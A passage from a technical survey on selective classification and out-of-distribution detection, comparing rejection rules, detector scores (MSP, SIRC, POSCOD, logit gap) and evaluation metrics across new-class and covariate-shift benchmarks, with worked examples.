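$$\sum_x g(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{t}\,r(x)+\alpha\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}\right],$$

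where $g(x)$ is the selector's decision and $r(x)$ is the classifier's probability of error if $x$ belongs to a known class. The bracket is the cost per unit of known-class probability that the selector accepts. To reach $t$ as cheaply as possible, it should accept the inputs with the lowest cost first. Multiplying the bracket by $t/(1-\alpha)$ doesn't change the order, so the best selector refuses $x$ when

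$$r(x)+c\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>\lambda,\qquad c=\frac{\alpha t}{1-\alpha}.$$

The threshold $\lambda$ is the value at which the selector accepts exactly a share $t$ of known-class inputs, if necessary by accepting or rejecting inputs at the threshold at random. Inputs that only new classes can produce have an infinite ratio, so the selector always rejects them.

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $t=0.9$, $c$ is 0.9. Suppose the threshold is 0.3:

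| Picture | Probability of error if known | Density ratio | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of a horse | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | Answer |
| Blur that could be a horse or a deer | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 | Refuse |
| Horse-like animal in a striped shadow | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.47 | Refuse |

With a threshold of 0.3, a selector that used only the probability of error would accept the striped shadow, and one that used only the density ratio would accept the blur.

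Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form from a limit on the share of all inputs that the selector may refuse. They turn this limit into a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ for refusing a known-class input and a cost $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting a new-class one. Mislabelling an accepted known-class input costs $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$. The best selector refuses when

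$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,r(x)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ gives Chow's rule, and setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ leaves only the density ratio. Unlike Franc and colleagues' rule, this one depends on the share of new-class inputs, which is usually unknown and may change over time.

Both results explain why even perfect class probabilities aren't enough. Suppose that, among deployment pictures with a certain blurred shape, 60% show zebras (a new class), 39% horses and 1% deer. The known-class probabilities leave out the zebras, so the probability of "horse" is $0.39/0.40$, or 97.5%. A classifier that learned these probabilities perfectly would answer "horse" with high confidence and be wrong on 61% of these pictures. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that thresholding the largest class probability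 can fail to match the best selector, whatever the threshold.

The formula also works under covariate shift if $p_{\text{in}}$ describes all deployment inputs with a valid label, including charcoal horses, and $r(x)$ is the probability of error on those inputs. In the two-world example, the density ratio on $[3,4]$ is then zero in world A and infinite in world B. A selector using the formula correctly accepts inputs in this interval in one world and refuses them in the other, but we cannot tell from unlabelled data which ratio to use.

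### Combining scores in practice

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed a combination before anyone had derived the best one. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) starts with a score $S_1$, such as the largest softmax output, which is good at separating right answers from wrong ones on known classes. It adds a score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for new classes, such as the total size of the network's internal features. The selector refuses when

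$$(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\left(1+e^{-k(S_2-m)}\right)$$

is too large, where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$. The constants $m$ and $k$ need only known-class data. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on those data, the defaults are $m=\mu-3\sigma$ and $k=1/\sigma$.

If $S_1$ is the largest softmax output, the first factor is the estimated probability of error. The second factor is 1.05 when $S_2$ is average, 2 when $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, and about 21 at six below. SIRC therefore behaves almost like the softmax score on ordinary inputs. Xia and Bouganis chose this shape because adding the scores they used made it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones on known classes.

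Because SIRC multiplies its two terms, a very confident prediction can cancel strong evidence of a new class. If a picture has an estimated error probability of 0.1% and an $S_2$ six standard deviations below average, its SIRC score is about 2.1%. An ordinary picture with an estimated error probability of 5% scores about 5.2%, so SIRC refuses the ordinary picture first. The optimal rule adds its two terms, so a large density ratio leads to refusal however confident the classifier is.

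Narasimhan and colleagues' plug-in rule replaces the unknown quantities in their formula with estimates. If $s_{\text{sc}}$ estimates the largest class probability and $s_{\text{ood}}$ estimates $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, the selector refuses when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,s_{\text{sc}}(x)-\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}(x)}<1-2c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}.$$

The plug-in rule's loss is close to the lowest possible if both estimates are accurate. However, most existing detector scores aren't density ratios, and the rule depends on their actual values as well as their order. In one test on CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule and SIRC used the same detector score. The plug-in rule had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve when the new classes were pictures of house numbers (0.204 against 0.270), but a higher one when they were pictures of textures (0.461 against 0.355).

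Another option is to keep two scores and two thresholds, and answer only when an input passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that this helped considerably when the new classes were very different from the known ones, but only marginally when they were similar. They argue that a single score can hardly do both jobs. The derivation above shows that one score is enough if it combines accurate estimates correctly. Two thresholds can even do worse than this combined score. With $c=0.9$ and both thresholds at 0.3, the selector would accept an input whose error probability and density ratio are both 0.29, for a combined score of 0.55, but refuse one with no chance of error and a ratio of 0.31, for a combined score of only 0.28. With poor estimates, two thresholds may still be the better choice. If the user can choose them on representative data,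 they can't do worse than either score alone, because either threshold can be set to accept everything.

### Learning the ratio from unlabelled deployment data

POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, estimates the density ratio from a labelled training sample and an unlabelled sample of deployment inputs. It assumes that a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled sample comes from new classes and the rest follows $P$.

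The method trains a second classifier to tell the two samples apart. If they are equally large, the probability that an input $x$ came from the training sample is

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}=\frac{1}{2-\pi+\pi\,\rho(x)},\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

Even an input that no new class could produce doesn't get a probability of 1, because the unlabelled sample also contains such inputs. With $\pi=0.2$, the highest possible value is $1/1.8$, or about 56%. An ordinary logistic model can approach 1, so it has the wrong shape. POSCOD instead uses

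$$\frac{1}{1+h+e^{u(x)}},$$

where $u(x)$ is a linear function of the network's features and training also sets $h\ge0$. The highest possible value of this expression is $1/(1+h)$, so the fitted $h$ reveals the share of new classes: with equal samples, $\pi=1-h$. The ratio then follows from the previous formula. If $\pi=0.2$ and an input has a 25% probability of coming from the training sample, its density ratio is $(4-1.8)/0.2=11$.

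The final score is the estimated probability of error plus $c$ times the estimated ratio, and the threshold is then set on known-class data so that the selector accepts the required share $t$. The model has exactly the correct functional form if the features of known and new inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Recovering $\pi$ also requires that the new-class distribution is not a mixture of $P$ and another distribution. If a tenth of the new inputs had the same distribution as the known ones, the method would count them as known.

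In 2024, Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with ResNet-50, an older image classifier, on ImageNet and five sets of new classes. Half the unlabelled images came from new classes. The table shows the area under the curve of SCOD risk against known-class acceptance, in percent, with $\alpha=0.5$, where lower is better.

| New classes | Largest softmax output | Learned ratio alone | SIRC with learned ratio | POSCOD |
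|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard: other ImageNet categories | 17.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| NINCO: mostly similar species | 13.6 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| iNaturalist: plants | 9.4 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Textures | 12.2 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenImage-O: varied objects | 11.1 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

The large improvement over either score alone supports the theory, but the evidence that SIRC has the wrong shape is weaker. Franc and colleagues also learned a ratio from clean examples of the new classes and chose the best constants for both rules on the test data. The gap on SSB-Hard then narrowed, with SIRC at 6.6 and the linear rule at 5.9, and SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO. Much of SIRC's disadvantage in the table therefore comes from the default constants.

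POSCOD's unlabelled training images came from the same new-class datasets as its test images. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a related method, which also learns the ratio from unlabelled data, both with and without this match. When the new classes in training matched those in the test, the method had the best result on five of seven test sets. When the new classes in training came from a collection of random images instead, it was best on only one of five. Their plug-in rule, which uses only known-class training data, was best on the other four.

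### When the deployment data also contain charcoal horses

POSCOD attributes any excess of deployment inputs over $P$ to new classes. Suppose 60% of deployment pictures are photographs of the ten known animals, 20% are charcoal drawings of them and 20% are photographs of zebras. Neither drawings nor zebras occur in training, so an ideal version of the method would estimate that 40% of the inputs are new and refuse them all. If the classifier could have labelled the drawings correctly, refusing them would lose correct answers on 20% of all inputs.

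The same can happen where inputs overlap. If violin-shaped pictures become twice as common, the learned ratio for them rises whether the extra pictures show violas or violins.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with an earlier method called WOODS, which trains a classifier and a detector together. The detector is trained to flag as many unlabelled deployment inputs as possible while accepting nearly all training inputs. In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits, and the unlabelled data were 30% corrupted digits, 40% pictures of clothing and 30% ordinary digits. The detector separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy was 97.9% on ordinary digits and only 88.1% on corrupted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, WOODS's classification accuracy was 52.8%.

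These figures measure classification before the system refuses any inputs. The detector flags an input when all its logits are low, so learning to flag the corrupted images also lowered the logits for their correct labels. In such a system, accepting more inputs after training would not restore all the lost correct answers.

Bai and colleagues' remedy, SCONE, requires the detector to accept training inputs by a wide margin. This also raises the logits of inputs with similar features, and accuracy rose to 96.5% on the corrupted digits and 84.7% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The supporting theory assumes that every covariate-shifted input lies close, in feature space, to a training input with the same label, which is the kind of assumption about labels that the two-world argument requires. The assumption fails in world A, where the inputs on $[3,4]$ are far from any training input. It also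 does not prevent the detector from accepting new classes that are close to known ones, such as the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

The more recent *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* detects covariate shift on purpose with the same kind of data, ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. Its method first marks the unlabelled images farthest from the ordinary ones as shifted and the nearest as ordinary. It then extends both groups to their neighbours and trains a classifier on the result. The known classes were those of ImageNet, and the shifted images showed those classes in newly collected photographs, paintings and sketches, corrupted photographs or AI-generated pictures. The average AUROC was 98.2% when half the unlabelled images were shifted, and 91.6% when only 5% were.

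A ratio learned from a classifier's later layers can still respond to style. In the same experiments, features from a much later layer gave an AUROC of 97.0%, even though none of the images belonged to a new class. A selector that refused whatever this method flagged would therefore have refused mostly images with a valid label. The same happened to the capitals in the letter experiment of Goldwasser and colleagues.

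### What a few deployment labels can settle

If worlds A and B are the only possibilities, one correct label for an input on $[3,4]$ shows which one is real. In practice, a group of unfamiliar inputs may include both known and new classes, and the classifier may mislabel some inputs from the known classes. The user then needs enough labels to estimate how often the classifier would be right on that group.

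If the classifier correctly answers all 59 inputs in a random sample from the group, the binomial bound from threshold certification shows that its error rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence. A 2% limit requires 149 inputs, all answered correctly. Any wrong answer counts as an error, whether it is a zebra labelled "horse" or a charcoal deer labelled "horse". The user must choose the group before looking at the labels, and divide the permitted failure probability among the groups if there are several.

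These labels may take little extra work to collect. If a person already handles the inputs that the selector refuses, recording their decisions labels exactly the group in question. Once the group passes the test, the selector can start to accept it. If half the labels are "zebra", accepting the whole group would be a mistake. The labels can then help train a rule that separates drawings from zebras, but certifying the new rule requires fresh labels.

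*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reduces labelling by using gradients to choose the most informative deployment inputs for people to label, then trains both the classifier and the new-class detector on those labels. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same strategy for deployment data that mix ordinary, covariate-shifted and new-class inputs. Inputs chosen this way are useful for training but are not a random sample, so their error rate can't be used in the binomial bound. A user who wants a certificate also has to set aside a random sample of deployment inputs and have it labelled.

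## Do out-of-distribution detectors respond to new classes or to changed appearance?

Most out-of-distribution detectors compute a score from a trained classifier and flag inputs that score low, without using labels from deployment. Many test sets contain both new classes and changed appearance, so a detector can succeed by responding to either. In experiments that separate the two, many detectors have responded more strongly to changed appearance.

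### Two goals for a detector

In new-class detection, the detector should flag only inputs whose true label is outside $\mathcal{Y}$, such as a zebra when the classifier has labels only for dogs and cats. In failure detection, it should flag every input the classifier gets wrong, as Averly and Chao propose. In some older tests, the goal was to flag any input that differs from the training data.

| Input | Flag any change | New-class detection | Failure detection |
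|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Photograph of a zebra | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A detector of any change must flag the sketch that the classifier labels correctly, while a new-class detector and a failure detector must accept it. The last two differ only on known-class inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which a failure detector must flag and a new-class detector must accept. Of these two, only failure detection matches selective risk.

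According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), most papers on out-of-distribution detection state catching a classifier's mistakes as their goal, but test detectors against an "outlier" label that ignores the classifier's answer. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier for apes and bears receives a picture of an ape of a breed missing from the training data. We can check whether the classifier called it an ape even if we disagree about whether the picture is an outlier.

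The meaning of "failure detection" has also changed. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) contrasts an older definition, which leaves out new classes, with the newer one in the table.

### AUROC

Most of these tests report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of acceptable inputs that the detector accepts against the share of unacceptable inputs that it also lets through. The area under it equals the probability defined earlier, generalized here to any goal:

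$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[s(x_a)>s(x_r)]+\tfrac12\Pr[s(x_a)=s(x_r)],$$

where $x_a$ is a random input that the detector should accept and $x_r$ a random input that it should flag. Suppose two acceptable inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unacceptable ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to rank inputs the wrong way round.

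The goal decides which inputs are acceptable. The same scores can therefore have one AUROC for new-class detection and another for failure detection.

### New classes with little change in appearance

Yang and colleagues took the images in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new classes, from the same collection as ImageNet-1K, which keeps changes in appearance small. They used the dataset to test nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

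The baseline was maximum softmax probability (MSP). Max-Logit uses the largest logit instead, and Energy uses $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which depends on all the logits. ViM combines logits with the network's internal features, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training features. ASH-B and ReAct modify the internal features before computing a score.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues used OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different image collection. They also used two sets of known classes with changed appearance. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, toys and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. The table gives the average AUROC for new-class detection, in percent.

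| Detector | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the newer detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B to pictures that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more of these pictures than ImageNet-OOD, which would explain why the advantage disappeared there.

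Every value in the last two columns is below 50%, so a sketch of a known class usually scored lower than a photograph of a new class. Some of those low scores are useful, because the classifiers mislabel many sketches. But MSP also did better at failure detection, where the detector should accept only the correctly labelled sketches. Its AUROC for sketches and ImageNet-OOD together was 76.8%, compared with 64.7% for ViM and 47.2% for KNN.

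### Three checks on the response to appearance

The renditions might be easier to flag than the new classes simply because they are further from the training photographs. To account for this, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to how far the pictures were from the nearest ImageNet-1K picture. They measured distance in the features of a network that had learned without labels from a separate image collection. For each group, they computed the AUROC against ImageNet-1K and then fitted a line to each dataset:

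$$\text{AUROC}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{distance}.$$

For Energy, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 for the renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 for the new classes. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, while those for MSP did. At similar distances, the three newer detectors flagged unusual pictures of known classes more readily than ordinary pictures of new ones. This result depends on the choice of distance. Also, the difference in $\alpha$ equals the gap at every distance only if the two lines have the same slope.

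The second check used five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a detector that uses it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs and to score noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Image statistics and the structure of the network are therefore enough to make a detector react to blur, even when the network has learned nothing about classes. A trained network may respond differently.

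The third check used a single photograph of an ostrich, which a trained network labelled correctly. MSP and three newer detectors all scored it higher than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and its MSP score was higher than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The figure fell to 83.7% for Energy and to between 61% and 62% for ViM and ReAct. One picture proves little, but these scores dropped even though neither the correct label nor the prediction had changed.

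These reactions cost a selective predictor correct answers. For each detector, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified pictures of known classes it also rejects:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
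| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP lost the fewest correct answers on the changed pictures, but it still lost about half of them on corrupted photographs.

### Where Max-Logit's advantage comes from

Max-Logit beat MSP slightly at detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. But it was worse at failure detection, with an AUROC of 84.1% against 86.9%, although both goals require flagging every new-class picture. To see why, let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on known-class photographs. The AUROC for new-class detection is then a weighted average,

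$$a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the first term compares correctly classified photographs with new-class pictures, and the second compares misclassified ones with them.

In Yang and colleagues' breakdown, the AUROC for separating correctly classified photographs from new-class pictures was 86.9% for MSP and 86.3% for Max-Logit. The AUROC for separating misclassified photographs from new-class pictures was 54.7% for MSP and 61.8% for Max-Logit. If accuracy is 76%, the weighted averages are 79.2% and 80.4%, so Max-Logit's advantage comes entirely from scoring misclassified photographs above new-class pictures. This doesn't help a selective predictor, because accepting either kind of input produces an error. Max-Logit was also worse at separating correctly classified photographs from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 77.7% against MSP's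 86.4%.

### When detectors must accept changed pictures of known classes

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* requires a detector to accept images from known classes whatever their appearance and to flag images from new ones. One of its three benchmarks simulates a hospital system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images come from one collection in the Valencian region. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other sources but flag bone X-rays, CT scans and unrelated pictures.

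The same paper proposes a score called SEM, which tries to remove the effect of style:

$$\text{SEM}(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the estimated density of the network's final features, which reflect both class and style. The features $x_n$ are averages and standard deviations from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. If class and style were independent, dividing $p(x)$ by $p(x_n)$ would leave only the information about class. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If most positive X-rays came from one machine, for example, class and style would be correlated, and the division could remove useful information about both.

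In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the full-spectrum test to ImageNet-1K. They added corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs to the pictures a detector should accept, and left the new classes unchanged. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the harder new classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the easier ones. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on the harder classes. MOS, which arranges the known classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

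Part of this drop is desirable for a selective predictor. The classifier's accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, when the changed pictures were included. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score could accept every known-class picture and reject every new one, and about 46% of the resulting answers would still be wrong. Refusing a sketch that the classifier mislabels is an error in the full-spectrum test but a success in failure detection.

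Better training can help with both problems. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised accuracy on the enlarged set of known-class pictures to 57.5%. It also raised the AUROC of the SHE detector on the harder new classes from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in their full-spectrum test.

### Comparing scores on all kinds of failure

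Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields whose methods had rarely been compared with one another. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes wildlife photographs, tissue slides, and house numbers. It covers ordinary test images, corrupted images, subclasses missing from training, and new classes.

They preferred the area under the risk-coverage curve to AUROC because some methods also change the classifier. If a training method makes the classifier worse, the added mistakes may be easy to spot, so the AUROC for detecting failures can rise even though more errors go undetected.

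No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. Detectors designed for new classes had a consistent advantage only when those classes looked very different from the training data, such as house numbers given to an object classifier. On CIFAR-100, for example, a distance-based detector reduced the area under the curve from 0.238 to 0.219 for similar-looking new classes, but increased it from 0.070 to 0.158 for missing subclasses.

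The softmax baseline may be even stronger than many published comparisons suggest. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very confident softmax outputs to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank those inputs against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 85.9% to 94.9%.

### Training for both kinds of failure

A common way to improve new-class detection is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known labels on pictures from an outside collection. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most new-class test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A network trained to have low confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar pictures can also have low confidence on unfamiliar pictures of known classes.

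Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, observed a similar conflict in failure detection. When they fine-tuned a network with outlier exposure, it became harder to detect which corrupted pictures the network had misclassified. Their method therefore learns two separate corrections. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W+BA.$$

AugMix trains one correction for changed appearance, and outlier exposure trains another for new classes. The final network adds half of each. Users can change these proportions without retraining, for example if they expect more bad weather than new objects.

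Zhu and Zhang combined 15 kinds of corruption with six sets of new classes, which gave 90 mixtures at each level of severity. They summarized performance by the harmonic mean of two AUROCs. One measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers on corrupted pictures, and the other how well it separates those pictures from new classes. The results for CIFAR-100, in percent, were:

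| Training | Mild corruption | Stronger corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3 | 68.1 |
| AugMix correction | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Outlier-exposure correction | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Both corrections | 83.7 | 79.3 |

Combining the corrections helped more when the corruption was stronger. The evidence for training them separately is less clear. Fine-tuning the whole network on both objectives at once gave a lower harmonic mean than training them separately (81.4% under mild corruption), but a better area under the risk-coverage curve at an intermediate severity (0.143 against 0.149).

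The new classes in these CIFAR tests included house numbers, textures and scenes, which also look unlike the training pictures, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement comes from recognising new classes. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with mild frost as the corruption and a cleaner set of new classes, the method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.188 to 0.160.

The older finding about softmax also held in Zhu and Zhang's experiments with a vision transformer. After the AugMix correction, MSP had a harmonic mean of 89.4% under mild corruption. The five other scores tested on the same network, including Max-Logit, Energy and KNN, ranged from 85.5% to 88.1%.

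### Do the findings hold for larger models?

Larger networks detect new classes better, but they still miss many. At thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, the detectors that Li and colleagues tested also accepted these shares of ImageNet-OOD:

| Network | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% |

Max-Logit was slightly worse than MSP on the older network but clearly better on the larger one. The finding that newer scores barely improve on MSP for new classes therefore doesn't hold for every network. But DINOv2's training images may have included some of the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues saw AUROC rise sharply for other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD.

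Zhang and colleagues compared a smaller DINOv2 network with a conventionally trained network of the same type. DINOv2 was better in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP was clearly better only on the easier new classes.

Despite these results, larger networks may still react to appearance. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, described earlier, found in its 2026 experiments that changed pictures of known classes were still easy to detect. The DINOv2 results are also weak evidence about the general-purpose models of late 2026, because DINOv2 dates from 2023.

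Li and colleagues argue that scale does not solve a basic problem, which is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits. A photograph with several known objects can get a low score because several labels fit. The AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Conversely, pictures of stripes, a new class, scored much like ordinary photographs.

Estimating how common an input is in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs, from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats, from ten equally common breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would score every dog as more unusual than any cat, although both have valid labels.

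Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, the detectors accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Li and colleagues count these acceptances as detection failures, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so for a selective predictor each acceptance is an error only if the model's answer is wrong.

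## Which confidence scores work best when both shifts occur?

Detectors designed to flag new classes often reject sketches that the classifier labels correctly. A selective predictor needs a score that ranks inputs by how likely the classifier is to label them correctly, whatever the source of error. On several large image classifiers, the gap between the two largest logits does this better than softmax scores. Combining this gap with the input's distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training examples improves the ranking further. The gains are small or absent on some other networks and on text, and few experiments include many covariate-shifted inputs and many new-class inputs together.

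### Measuring the whole curve

Most comparisons use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort $N$ test inputs from most to least confident, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026),

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k.$$

Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates $R_1$ to $R_5$ are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their mean, the AURC, is 0.197. A perfect ordering would put both mistakes last and have an AURC of 0.13. Random orderings have an average AURC of 0.4, which is the error rate on all five answers.

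AURC depends on the classifier as well as the score, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes for the score to catch. Heng and Soh therefore also report a normalised form, which they take from Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*:

$$\text{NAURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{R-\text{AURC}^*}.$$

Here $\text{AURC}^*$ is the AURC of the perfect ordering, and $R$ is the error rate at full coverage. NAURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and averages 1 over random orderings. In the example, NAURC is $(0.197-0.13)/(0.4-0.13)$, or about 0.25.

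AURC puts most of its weight on confident mistakes. With 1,000 inputs, a mistake on the input with the highest confidence score adds about 7,500 times as much to AURC as a mistake on the one with the lowest, because it raises every $R_k$ instead of only $R_N$. Rabanser and Papernot mention an alternative, AUGRC, which multiplies the risk by coverage to reduce this emphasis on low coverage.

Cattelan and Silva point out that two curves can also cross, in which case the better score depends on the coverage the user needs. For this reason, Liang and colleagues also average the risk over only the lowest 10% or 50% of coverage levels. The AURC values below are percentages, so a value of 5 means an average error rate of 5% across coverage levels.

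### Three types of error and the scale of the logits

Liang and colleagues divide a classifier's mistakes into three types:

- **Type A:** errors on ordinary inputs from the training distribution.
- **Type B:** errors on new-class inputs.
- **Type C:** errors on covariate-shifted inputs.

A perfect new-class detector would prevent only type B errors. Liang and colleagues look for one score that catches all three types and needs no access to the training data. They argue against the largest softmax output because its ranking depends on the overall scale of the logits. If we multiply all logits by $\lambda$ and call the largest one $z_{(1)}$, the largest softmax output is

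$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge2}e^{-\lambda(z_{(1)}-z_{(j)})}}.$$

Take two pictures and a classifier with four labels:

| | Logits | Largest softmax output | Gap between top two logits | Softmax after doubling | Gap after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 4, 3, −6, −6 | 73.1% | 1 | 88.1% | 2 |
| Second picture | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 71.1% | 2 | 94.8% | 4 |

Doubling the logits changes neither predicted label, but the softmax score now ranks the second picture first. At the original scale, the second picture's three moderately close rival classes together outweigh the first picture's single close one. As the scale grows, the closest rival matters more, and Liang and colleagues prove that the softmax ranking approaches the ranking by logit gap, which is the same at every scale.

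*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature scaling, which rescales logits in this way, leaves the softmax ranking unchanged. This is true with two labels, because the softmax output then depends only on the gap between the two logits, but the example shows that it can fail with four.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. If the original softmax outputs were accurate probabilities, the first picture would be safer to answer, and the gap would rank the two pictures in the wrong order. Whether the gap helps therefore has to be tested empirically.

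Cattelan and Silva trace the idea's practical use to a 1990 system by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Liang and colleagues add a geometric version, which divides each logit by the length of its weight vector in the network's last layer. This turns the logits into distances from decision boundaries in feature space. In most of their experiments, the two versions performed similarly.

### The most confident answers

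Liang and colleagues tested EVA, a large image classifier, on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, copies of them with 19 kinds of corruption, and 17,256 OpenImage-O pictures of new classes. The table gives the average risk, in percent, over the lowest 10% of coverage levels and over all levels.

| Score | Ordinary, lowest 10% | Ordinary and new classes, lowest 10% | Ordinary and new classes, all levels | All three sets, lowest 10% | All three sets, all levels |
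|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.16 | 1.04 | 11.7 | 0.34 | 5.43 |
| Largest softmax output | 3.20 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 5.21 | 6.56 |
| SIRC | 2.23 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 4.61 | 6.52 |
| Max-Logit | 5.53 | 21.1 | 14.9 | 9.53 | 8.33 |
| Energy | 8.13 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
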